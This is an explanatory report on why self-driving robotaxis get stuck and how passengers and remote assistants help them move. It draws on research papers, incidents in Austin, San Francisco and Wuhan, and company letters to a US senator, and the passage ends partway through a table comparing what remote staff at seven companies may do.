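# Human guidance for self-driving cars that get stuck: from a passenger's or remote assistant's suggestion to a manoeuvre

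## Why self-driving cars get stuck and what help a person can give

In a self-driving car, an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, steers, brakes and watches the road in place of a human driver. Companies run such cars as robotaxis in Chinese and American cities, and the cars finish most of their trips without trouble. Occasionally, one stops short of its destination and stays there even though nothing in the traffic gives it a good reason to wait, which is called immobilisation. A person looking at the same street can often see the way out at once. Using that person's suggestion is difficult because software has to work out what the person meant, turn it into manoeuvres the car can perform, and decide whether to act on it.

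### From sensors to steering

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence of stages that automated driving systems have traditionally used. Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position and a size. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go. Planning then computes a trajectory, the exact path and speed for the next few seconds, that avoids collisions and obeys traffic law. Control carries out the trajectory through the steering, accelerator and brakes. Some newer systems combine several of these stages in one neural network. In a system with separate stages, the planner works from perception's list rather than the sensor data, so it computes the trajectory as if any mistakes in the list were correct.

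One common way to plan is to propose many paths and discard the bad ones. The lunar rover software in *Full Stack Navigation, Mapping, and Planning for the Lunar Autonomy Challenge* (2026) works this way. At each cycle, the planner generates a fixed set of short arcs ahead of the rover, each with its own rate of turn. It calculates a rock's radius as r = wd/2f, where w is the rock's width in the camera image, d its distance and f the camera's focal length, and adds the rover's own radius as a buffer. It then discards any arc that touches a buffered rock. If the perception software doubles a rock's width by mistake, the planner calculates twice the true radius and discards safe arcs.

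Sometimes the rover rules out every arc it could follow. If its speed has also stayed below a quarter of what it should be for two or three seconds, it backs up for a set time and plans again. A robotaxi may not be able to reverse if there is traffic behind it.

Other planners use optimisation, starting from one trajectory and repeatedly adjusting it to lower a penalty score. These can get stuck in a different way, because the search can end at a poor trajectory when a better one lies on the other side of an obstacle. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) reports simulations in which one such planner braked for the obstacles ahead because its search had ended at a poor local solution like this.

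### How a planner runs out of paths

*Large Language Model-assisted Autonomous Vehicle Recovery from Immobilization* (Bao and Li, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car travelling in the right-hand lane with passengers who do not drive. The car in front breaks down. The left-hand lane is empty except for a paper bag, which the perception system mistakes for a solid obstacle. The planner rejects every path straight ahead because of the broken-down car and every path to the left because of the bag, so the car stops and remains stuck.

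A small object can block a lane for a self-driving car. Suppose a bag half a metre across lies in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. That leaves 1.5 metres on each side, so a car 2 metres wide cannot get past, even before the planner adds a safety margin. The geometry is correct, and the car's only error is labelling the bag as an obstacle.

False obstacles are a familiar problem. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, includes an empty bag as an example, and *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) uses a smoking manhole cover. Engineers who test planners have also begun to treat needless stops as faults. *SafePlanner* (2026), a method for testing planners in simulation, checks for "immobility" as well as collisions,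 and this includes cases where a car stops for a crash that was never going to happen.

If the bag were gone but a solid line separated the lanes, the left-hand lane would be clear and a human driver would probably cross the line with care. A planner that treats the line as an absolute rule would discard every trajectory across it. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a similar problem across much of the city. Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, had its cars call for remote guidance whenever they met a traffic light that was not working. When a whole section of the city lost power, the requests overwhelmed the staff, and many cars stopped and blocked traffic. Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, gave this account at a federal safety forum covered in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). Drutchas concluded that in such conditions the car should treat the junction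 as a four-way stop and proceed without waiting for an answer.

A self-driving car can also get stuck when the lane is clear and the line is broken, but the left-hand lane is full of slow traffic. Every path into that lane then crosses another car's predicted path. Human drivers edge forward, catch someone's eye and wait for that person to hold back. A planner that requires a gap before it moves may wait as long as the queue lasts. Bao and Li count dense interaction at critical spots among the causes of immobilisation. They cite a Waymo car in California that could not find a feasible way out of a roundabout and went round 17 times before engineers rescued it remotely. Because the car kept moving, a test based on speed alone would not have detected that it was stuck.

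The help a stuck car needs depends on why it is stuck. If it has stopped for a bag in the road, a person only has to tell it that the bag is soft and empty. If it has stopped at a solid line, the planner already has the facts but lacks permission to cross, which not everyone is entitled to give. If it is waiting for a gap in a queue of traffic, neither facts nor permission will create one, so the useful advice is about when to move or whether to take another route.

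Planners can be too strict in some situations and too lenient in others. The tests that strand a car behind a paper bag also keep cars out of real danger, and they already allow some manoeuvres they should reject. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars in November 2026 after 11 incidents in which its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes. Three of those incidents came days after a software update meant to reduce the problem.

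### Why stopping is not always safe

When an ADS cannot go on, its standard response is to stop. SAE International defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane or pull out of traffic first. The reasoning is that a stopped car will not run into anybody. Tandon and colleagues point out that this reasoning also assumes that everything around the car can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

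A car stuck behind the bag may just be waiting, with all its systems working and its planner retrying several times a second, without being in a minimal risk condition. Tandon and colleagues blur this distinction a little by describing remote help as beginning once the car has entered a minimal risk condition, whereas SAE International's definition requires only a situation that the ADS cannot manage. The distinction matters because leaving a minimal risk condition can require an authorisation that ending an ordinary wait does not.

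Most of the evidence that stopping causes its own problems comes from incident reports. Tandon and colleagues collected eleven, dated 2022 to 2026. San Francisco's transport agency complained of repeated unplanned stops in travel lanes that blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. In the city's North Beach neighbourhood, about ten robotaxis stopped at once and clogged the narrow streets. The most instructive report is from Austin, Texas, where several cars pulled over in severe weather, as their designers intended, but chose places where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

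One entry in the collection concerns a delivery robot, and two others concern cars that kept moving when they should not have. One of these cars drove away from police officers, and others went through emergency scenes and into downed wires. Tandon and colleagues call the list a small sample and note that no central reporting system exists. The list shows that stopping can do harm, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does or to weigh these cases against the crashes that stopping prevented.

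Larger failures have happened since. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service froze in Wuhan, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure". Nobody reported injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars hit from behind. Advice about the road ahead helps a car whose planner has run out of options, but it does little when the car's systems have gone down, so it would probably have been useless in Wuhan.

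The best-known case occurred during the mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, an emergency medical services commander told a city hearing covered by The Austin Chronicle. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* uses a bystander's video to reconstruct what happened next. The car stood sideways, partway through a U-turn, while people shouted at it to go. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff. The officer took roughly another 30 seconds to get into the front seat, then nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance had meanwhile found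 another route.

The blockage does not seem to have harmed patients. Robert Luckritz, the head of the emergency medical service, told reporters there was no reason to believe it affected outcomes and that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds, CBS News reported. Tandon and colleagues present the incident as a fallback stop that went wrong, but that may not be right. Waymo says the car was turning round to clear the way, and a half-finished U-turn looks more like a planner failing to complete a manoeuvre than a deliberate minimal risk condition.

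A second blockage the same night got less attention but is more relevant to guidance. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, and four or five Waymo cars queued at a junction with ambulances behind them. Firefighters and police officers at the scene had full authority and correctly waved the cars on for several minutes, while the light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders had contacted Waymo's remote assistance. A police lieutenant told the hearing that the cars obeyed traffic signals more than they obeyed officers. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, quotes its July 2026 letter to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

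### Who can help, and what they can see

Help can come from a passenger, a person at a distance, or someone who walks up to the car. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who drives. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the automated driving system (ADS) information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the ADS still does all the driving. The assistant may supply a new goal or a new path round roadworks. In one of SAE's examples, the ADS stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS.

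When a car is stopped by a paper bag, a bystander might not be able to tell remote assistance from remote driving. The difference matters if a child runs out from behind a broken-down car. With remote assistance, the automated driving system (ADS) is still responsible for seeing the child and braking, whereas with remote driving that responsibility falls to a person connected over a network. Companies differ in how much they let their remote staff do, and their terms differ accordingly. BSI (2023), the British standards body, broadens remote assistance to include advice to the car's occupants and other road users, but excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention.

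Some engineers use "teleoperation" for both remote assistance and remote driving, so SAE International avoids the word. In the manhole simulation's teleoperation mode, the operator never touches a steering wheel. The car stops after 6 seconds and requests help at 31 seconds. The operator studies the scene, and the software proposes a path straight through the supposed obstacle. The operator confirms the path at 61 seconds, the car drives it, and normal automated driving resumes at 78 seconds. By SAE International's test, this is much closer to assistance than to driving.

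Remote driving has drawbacks even when the remote person has full control. In the closed-track trials in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation*, participants drove a prototype from its driver's seat and from a remote station, with and without a moving platform that simulated the feel of the road. Speed, steering and acceleration values were all significantly higher in remote driving, and participants rated the experience worse. The moving platform made no measurable difference.

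A person at the car, such as a company technician or the officer in Austin, can look at the whole scene and drive the car if it has a steering wheel. But they have to get there first and may need the company's cooperation. During the San Francisco power cut, one emergency crew spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching a Waymo representative, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

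A passenger is already in the car when it gets stuck, but the standard vocabulary has no category for a passenger who helps. SAE International defines a passenger as a user with "no role in the operation of that vehicle". Someone in the back seat who says "it's only a bag" is neither remote nor driving. The closest example in the standard is a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. Under the standard, the officer only creates conditions for the automated driving system (ADS) to take into account. Bao and Li argue for giving passengers a larger part because remote staff are expensive and handing over the wheel excludes everyone who cannot drive, whereas anyone who can speak can make a suggestion.

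A passenger can watch the bag lift in the wind, hear a siren two streets away, or notice that the driver of the broken-down car is waving people past. But the passenger cannot see the perception system's list of objects. From the back seat, the car seems to have stopped behind a breakdown, so the obvious suggestion is "go round it", which the planner has already rejected. The passenger may never mention the bag, because people don't expect a bag to be the problem. There may also be no passenger able to help. The Austin car was on its way to a pick-up, some passengers cannot see the road, and others are asleep. One rider in Los Angeles fell asleep on the way home and woke to firefighters opening the door, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026).

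A remote assistant has roughly the opposite view. With the right display, like the one in the manhole simulation, the assistant can see which object or constraint is keeping the car from moving and address it directly. But the assistant has not seen what led up to the stop, and sees only what the cameras capture and the connection transmits. Even with training and a better display, assistants can make mistakes. In January 2026 a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that it could pass a school bus, and the car did so, according to a preliminary federal investigation reported by The Texas Tribune (2026).

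## Recognising that the car is stuck and asking for help

Before anyone can guide a stuck car, its software has to detect that the car is stuck. Detecting a stop is easy, but the software also has to distinguish routine stops, such as those at red lights, from the few that will not end on their own. It has to do this early enough for help to be useful.

### Telling a stuck car from a waiting one

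Bao and Li built StuckSolver, a program that uses a large language model to get a simulated self-driving car moving again. It first checks that the car has not reached its destination, then that its speed has stayed below 5 km/h, about walking pace, for more than 1 second. A car that meets both conditions may still have a good reason to wait, so the language model checks for one using the front camera image and the distances and speeds of nearby objects. It considers traffic lights, signs and roadworks, then any people or vehicles the car might be giving way to, and then obstacles. If it finds that the car is only waiting, StuckSolver returns nothing and the planner carries on as before.

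In one of Bao and Li's scenes, the self-driving car has stopped at a red light while pedestrians cross, and StuckSolver correctly does nothing. In another, a stationary car's open door blocks the lane, and StuckSolver classifies the self-driving car as stuck. The light will change and the pedestrians will finish crossing, but the door may stay open. Bao and Li do not report how often StuckSolver raises a false alarm or misses a stuck car, so the scenes only illustrate how its detection works.

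A queue is harder to judge than a red light. The self-driving car should wait behind a car that is waiting for traffic, but go round one that has broken down. For the first few seconds, the two look much the same from behind. A breakdown becomes clearer if the light turns green and the car in front stays put, its hazard lights come on, or the cars beyond it drive away. A longer time limit gives the software more time to collect these clues but delays the call for help.

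With a time threshold of 1 second, almost every red light and stop sign triggers a query to the language model. Each query takes 2.8 seconds on average, but this delay matters little because the car is already stationary. The greater risk is that the model wrongly classifies the car as stuck. Its plan then replaces the planner's, and the car may pull out when it should have waited. Raising the speed threshold or lowering the time threshold makes queries more frequent, until the model is running almost continuously.

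False alarms are a bigger problem if they go straight to a person. If a car makes 30 ordinary stops an hour and each one takes up a minute of an assistant's time, one assistant could look after only two cars. Late alarms let traffic build up behind the car. On a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, one arrives every six seconds, so a car that waits 30 seconds before asking for help has about five vehicles behind it, and one that waits two minutes has about twenty. By then it may have no room to reverse. It probably makes sense to use a short time limit for an automatic check and a longer one for calling a person.

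The test's speed threshold involves a similar choice. A threshold close to zero misses a car that keeps edging towards a gap it will never get, while one of 15 km/h picks out many cars that are just following a cyclist.

California's regulator uses much longer times because it wants to record disruptive stops, not end them. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a "stoppage event" as a complete stop that lasts a set time and needs outside help to end. Stopping at a light, giving way and picking up passengers do not count. Companies must include stops of 30 seconds in their monthly totals and report stops of two minutes individually. The commission chose two minutes to catch the stops most likely to be disruptive or hazardous without collecting many minor ones.

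The condition about outside help is hard to verify. Waymo (2026) pointed out in a filing to the commission that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can always be certain the help was necessary. The car's own test has the same weakness, because a car that would have freed itself in ten seconds can look the same as one that will stay stuck.

### Choosing the question

A car that needs help can ask a person about a single fact, ask them to approve a plan, or ask what to do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies described their practice in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator investigating remote assistance. Waymo's letter describes requests ranging from checking whether someone is in the car to suggesting a path round an obstacle.

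A yes-or-no question about one fact is the easiest to answer because the person only has to look. But the wording can mislead. If an empty bag is lying in the lane, the answer to "Is the lane clear?" depends on whether "clear" means empty or safe to drive through. Asking "Is it safe to cross?" instead of "Is the traffic light off?" means the person must also judge approaching traffic, and the answer may be out of date by the time it reaches the car. One wrong answer may be enough to send a car into danger, as the school bus case in Austin shows.

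Choosing which fact to ask about is also difficult. A planner that treats perception's list of objects as correct has no basis for asking whether the bag is solid. To ask a useful question, the software has to identify the object or rule blocking every path and estimate how likely it is to have misjudged that object or rule.

Asking for approval avoids some of this, because the car shows what it plans to do. Motional's cars stop and send the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's assistants can approve choices that would take the car outside its usual permitted behaviour. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe similar German and Swiss rules for cars that have reached a minimal risk condition. The operator checks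 the manoeuvres the car proposes and accepts one if it is suitable.

Approving a plan takes more judgement than confirming a fact, because the remote assistant has to assess the space, the traffic and the rules along the whole path. "Approve this plan?" could also mean "Is it legal?", "Is it safe?" or "Is it better than waiting?" When the screen shows only one plan, the assistant can easily accept a tolerable one without looking for a better one. If the assistant only answers "no", the car stays where it is and gets no information about what was wrong with the plan.

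An open request puts the most work on the person. Under the German rules, the operator must suggest an alternative manoeuvre if the stationary car asks for one. According to Kröger and Brettin, a remote operator may have to understand the scene inside and outside the car, check that the cause of the stop has gone, and work out how to rejoin the traffic. They expect more errors when a person who has had little to do suddenly faces a demanding case, but they base this on the nature of the work and did not test it on operators. An open request can also mislead the person by leaving out why the car stopped, so they may suggest "go round" when the planner has already rejected it.

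The reasons cars ask for help change as their planners improve. Motional says that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles has fallen from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent now, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These shares don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

### Whom to ask, and what happens if nobody answers

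It makes sense to ask a passenger when the missing fact is easy to see or hear from the seat. Many passengers could answer "Is the bag in the left-hand lane empty?", and the question draws their attention to something they might never have mentioned. A remote assistant is a better choice when the answer depends on seeing the planned path or on authority that a passenger lacks. If the car is empty or the passenger is asleep, only a remote assistant can answer.

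Bao and Li did not test a rule like this in their simulations. They played the passenger themselves and spoke up when they thought it would help, so the software never had to decide whether to ask.

In current self-driving services, what a passenger knows may not reach the person advising the car. Waymo's support staff contact riders when the car detects an interrupted trip, but they do so to check on them and offer help. Riders are told to stay seated with their belts on, although they may get out if they choose. Tesla's remote staff can speak with a rider who asks for help. Motional's assistants can see only outside the car and get no sound from the cabin, so they would not hear a passenger say that an obstacle is only a bag.

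Companies also plan for cases where remote help is unavailable or fails. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if a remote specialist does not respond, for example by pulling off the freeway. If Motional's staff cannot resolve a problem remotely, the car stays in a minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it. A Waymo car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

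A slow reply can cause more trouble than a lost connection. According to Waymo's filing, a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic light waits until an assistant deals with the request. The connection is still working, so the plan for a lost connection apparently does not apply, and the car may be standing at a junction. A time limit on the request would help only if the car had a cautious action to take when time ran out.

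### How many requests the staff can answer

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Each assistant answers a request and then returns to a common pool, rather than watching the cars continuously.

If, for illustration, every request takes one minute, seventy assistants can answer 4,200 requests an hour, an average of at most 1.4 per car. If 500 cars ask for help at the same moment, the assistants answer 70 a minute, so the last ten cars wait seven minutes to reach a person. The table shows how the result changes under other illustrative assumptions.

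| Assistants available | Time per request | Most requests per car per hour | Wait for the last of 500 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 minute | 1.4 | 7 minutes |
| 70 | 10 seconds | 8.4 | 70 seconds |
| 20 | 1 minute | 0.4 | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 minute | 20 | None |

The row with ten-second answers may be the most realistic for an ordinary day. Waymo's letter to Markey says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant replies. But each request goes only to an assistant certified for that type, so fewer than 70 people may be able to answer it. The row with 20 assistants shows the effect this could have.

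The last row corresponds to one assistant for every three cars. SB 1246, a bill before the California Legislature in spring 2026, proposed that ratio as a minimum for robotaxi services. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 assistants on duty, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day, which could produce the long quiet spells and sudden demands that worry Kröger and Brettin. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can also adjust the ratio by offering fewer robotaxis when they are overloaded.

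Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies told Markey how often remote assistants step in, so it is impossible to say how close any company is to its limit. Waymo argues that the number of requests doesn't matter for judging how well its system performs, because its cars resolve most of them and sometimes send one when they could confidently proceed. That is a reasonable point about driving ability, but whether there are enough staff depends on how many requests arrive together and still need an answer.

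### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's attorney said at the federal forum that, during the power cut on 20 December 2025, the company's cars called for guidance at every dark traffic light. Waymo's written accounts differ. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars already treated dark lights as four-way stops and only occasionally asked a person to confirm that they could go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

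According to Waymo's filing to the California regulator, some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except in areas still without power.

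Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition. After more than 96 per cent of those stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo warns that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a city hearing in March 2026, mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars. The account also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. KTVU reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times.

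Staff size does not obviously explain the backlog. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer and had taken place in the six hours before the suspension, there would have been about 20 requests a minute, well below the 70 a minute in the example above. The requests may have come over a much shorter period, or only some of the staff may have been able to answer them. Cars caught in the congestion may also have sent other kinds of requests. Waymo's accounts do not give the number of requests, and at the hearing the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.

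Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they worked well in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Both accounts can be true, because requiring confirmation was harmless for a small fleet but became a problem when hundreds of cars met dark traffic lights on the same evening. Waymo was responsible for noticing that the rule no longer suited its fleet.

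Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. This is a better use of people's time, because one person can establish that the power is out across a district, rather than having many assistants confirm it junction by junction.

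The company also told the city hearing that it had begun to rank operational problems by priority. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the order can matter a great deal. If ten cars are stopped nose to tail, responding to the nine at the back won't get them moving until someone responds to the one at the front.

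## How a remote assistant's answer becomes a manoeuvre

A remote assistant's reply has to change something in a stuck car's software before the car can move. It may correct a fact, permit a path the planner had ruled out, or add a path for the planner to consider. The more detailed the reply, the less the automated driving system (ADS) has to decide. In remote driving, a person replaces the planner.

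### Where the reply enters the software

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods of remote help by the part of the driving software that the person replaces or works with. Three are forms of remote driving. In direct control, a person steers and brakes over the network. In shared control, the person does the same, but software on the car can overrule the person to prevent a collision. In trajectory guidance, the person sets a path and a speed, and the car follows them. The other three are forms of remote assistance, in which the car's own planner still computes the trajectory. The person places waypoints, chooses between paths the car suggests, or edits the car's list of perceived objects.

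Robotaxi companies use simpler inputs too. Waymo's *Fleet response* describes assistants who answer questions, mark lanes as closed, request a particular lane and, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Companies publish little about how their planners use these inputs, so the table shows typical arrangements, not any one company's design.

| Input | How it changes the planning | What the ADS still decides |
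|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Corrects a fact in the map or the list of objects | Manoeuvre, path, speed and timing |
| Approving a plan | Permits a path the planner has already found | When to start, how fast to go, whether to stop |
| Marking a lane closed | Removes the lane from the map or raises its cost | Which other lane to use, path, speed and timing |
| Requesting a lane | Sets a new short-term goal or lowers the lane's cost | When and how to change lane |
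| Drawing a path or waypoints | Adds a candidate path | The exact path, speed, and whether to follow it at all |
| Moving the car directly | Bypasses the planner | At most, when to brake or steer to avoid a collision |

### Answers and approvals

In an example from Waymo, a car reaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern and sends a remote assistant a request to identify which lane they are meant to close. The assistant can look through the outside cameras, rewind the video, and compare it with a three-dimensional view of what the car perceives. If the answer is "the left one", the planner can treat that lane as closed, as if the closure were on the map. The ADS still has to find a gap in the right-hand lane and choose its speed.

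An assistant who answers a question like this may never see the path that results. This keeps the task short, but the assistant can't notice when a correct answer has led to a bad plan. Having the assistant approve the plan lets them notice, provided the car has a plan to show.

Majstorović and colleagues describe how research systems produce a set of paths for the remote assistant to choose from. The software divides the area around the car into a grid and marks which parts are free. A search algorithm then grows a tree of random branches through the free space until it has found many drivable paths, favouring smooth ones that do not cross lane markings. The software groups similar paths and offers the best one from each group. If 25 paths pass a broken-down car on the left and 15 pass it on the right, the assistant sees two options. Once the assistant has chosen, the software adjusts the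 path to make it smoother and keep it clear of obstacles.

This doesn't help with the paper bag. The search looks for paths through space the car has classified as free, so if the car has classified the bag as solid, the assistant's screen shows no path past the breakdown. Someone has to correct that classification, or relax the limit the bag imposes, before the assistant has a path to approve.

### Closing a lane or asking for one

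Many planners give each possible path a penalty and choose the path with the lowest one. Suppose staying in the right-hand lane has a penalty of 10 and moving to the left-hand lane has a penalty of 14, because changing lanes carries some risk. When an assistant marks the right-hand lane as closed, the software could delete the paths along it or add 100 to their penalties. Either way, the planner chooses the left-hand lane.

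The two methods give different results if a lorry blocks the left-hand lane. If the software has deleted the closed lane, the car has no path and waits. If it has only raised the cost to 110, the planner may still send the car through the closed lane rather than keep it waiting. Deletion is safer when workers are in the lane, but it will strand the car if the assistant has closed the wrong lane.

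A lane request can work the other way round, by lowering the cost of the lane the assistant prefers and leaving the ADS to decide when to change lanes. Taking 6 off the cost of the left-hand lane brings it down to 8, so the planner chooses it. If a cyclist then comes alongside, the cost rises by 50 and the car stays in its lane until the cyclist has gone.

In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) designed a tablet interface around commands such as "bypass from left" and "wait". They mocked it up in 175 screens covering a police roadblock, heavy traffic and static obstacles, and evaluated it with 14 experienced remote operators. When a car requests help, the tablet shows only the commands that suit the reason the car stopped. The design assumes that the car can usually identify this reason. A car that misclassifies a bag as a solid object would report an obstacle, so the tablet might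 offer ways round it when the right command is to drive on.

Closing a lane leaves the planner fewer options, so a mistake will usually delay the car, although it can also push the car into a worse lane. Opening up space is riskier, because the planner may then use a path that was excluded for good reason.

*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, which includes the smoking manhole cover example, shows how an operator can give the planner more room. The planner must keep the car's distance along its route, θ, within a limit (θ ≤ θ<sub>stop</sub>). If the supposed obstacle is 20 metres ahead, the limit might be 15 metres. When the operator raises it to, say, 60 metres, the planner can compute a trajectory through the smoke. The limit is a single number, so changing it does not identify which object to ignore.

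In a second simulated scene, a concrete barrier has fallen off a lorry and really does block the lane. The planner also has limits on each side. If the right-hand limit is at r, the left-hand limit is at l, and the car is 2 metres wide, its centre must stay between r + 1 and l − 1. If the barrier leaves 1.5 metres of the lane free, so that r = 0 and l = 1.5, the centre would have to be above 1 and below 0.5, which is impossible. The operator draws a shape over the hard shoulder, and the software adds it to the drivable area. If that moves r to −1, the centre can lie between 0 and 0.5, and the planner finds a way through.

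After approving the new trajectory, the operator watches the whole manoeuvre because the car is outside the conditions it was built to handle. The operator can stop the manoeuvre at any point, and the approval signal repeats continuously to guard against connection errors. The changed limits stay in force until the operator hands control back. If the operator forgot, the planner would be left with limits meant for a different stretch of road.

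### Drawing a path

An assistant can also click a series of points on a camera image or map. Software joins the points into a path, and the car's planner tries to follow it while avoiding whatever it perceives nearby, so the car may not pass exactly through the points. In one version that Majstorović and colleagues describe, the points define a corridor within which the planner chooses its own trajectory. The assistant cannot easily change the path once the car is moving, which can make the car stop and start.

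In trajectory guidance, the person sets the speed as well, and the car does not replan. Majstorović and colleagues therefore count it as remote driving, even though the person may be using only a mouse. One research system accepts segments a few metres long and stops the car at the end of each one unless the person has added another.

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving a car a path. The 23 participants, who had no experience of remote operation, had two minutes to guide one to four simulated cars through motorway roadworks. They chose from paths the car suggested, placed waypoints, or drew a path by dragging the mouse. The cars handled speed and collision avoidance in all three cases.

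Choosing a suggested path worked best. It scored 82 out of 100 for usability, against 65 for waypoints and 58 for drawing, and participants rated its workload lowest. They missed the most requests when drawing, and the gap widened sharply when four cars needed help at once. Part of the reason is that, at the default zoom, getting a car through took at least three choices of path, compared with seven inputs for waypoints and ten for drawing.

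The result depends on the car having suitable paths to suggest. Colley and colleagues assumed that the car could still find such paths but lacked the permission or confidence to use them. That is true of a car behind a solid line, but not of one that has misjudged an obstacle. A company would probably want suggested paths for most requests, and waypoints for when the car has no suitable path left to suggest. Participants also asked to switch between methods.

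### Moving the car from a distance

Remote driving works even if the planner finds no manoeuvre, but it demands much more of the person and the connection. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024), eight specialists rated the six methods in the Munich classification for five situations in which a car gets stuck. They preferred remote assistance for a false obstacle, a badly parked car at a junction, and a vehicle blocking a lane beside a solid centre line. They preferred remote driving for a left turn across busy traffic, where the right moment to go keeps changing. They rated the two about equally for roadworks with a new lane layout.

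Shared control ranked first overall because it suits so many situations, but last for the false obstacle. The software that keeps a remote driver from hitting things also stops the car for false obstacles. The car could brake for the paper bag as a person steers past it, unless that person could also overrule the car's perception.

Brecht and colleagues recommend combining shared control, suggested paths and a tool for correcting perception. The specialists rated the systems from written descriptions and videos and did not operate any of them, so the rankings reflect expectations rather than measured performance. Still, their preference for remote driving in busy traffic points to a gap in what most companies offer. If a car is waiting for a space in a queue, an assistant who can only suggest a path can do little to help.

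Tesla is the exception among the companies that wrote to Markey because it lets staff drive the car remotely. Its letter describes this as a last resort. Staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says the car must be stationary. The software checks the quality of the connection and the health of the car before accepting commands, and then limits staff to 10 mph (about 16 km/h). Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a technician or the emergency services.

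Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. If the car is in the lane next to the hard shoulder, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

The 2 mph prompt is hard to classify. The assistant decides that the car should move and in which direction, which is close to driving, but gives a single command rather than steering continuously. Under SAE International's definitions, it matters whether the ADS is still watching for obstacles and able to stop, but Waymo does not explain whether it is. Tesla's staff have a similar command, a low-speed "nudge" forwards or backwards, which Tesla lists separately from direct control.

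### What the seven companies allow

The table combines the letters with figures that companies later gave Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, as published in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Delays are one-way, in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | What remote staff can do | Network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's choices or suggest others | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
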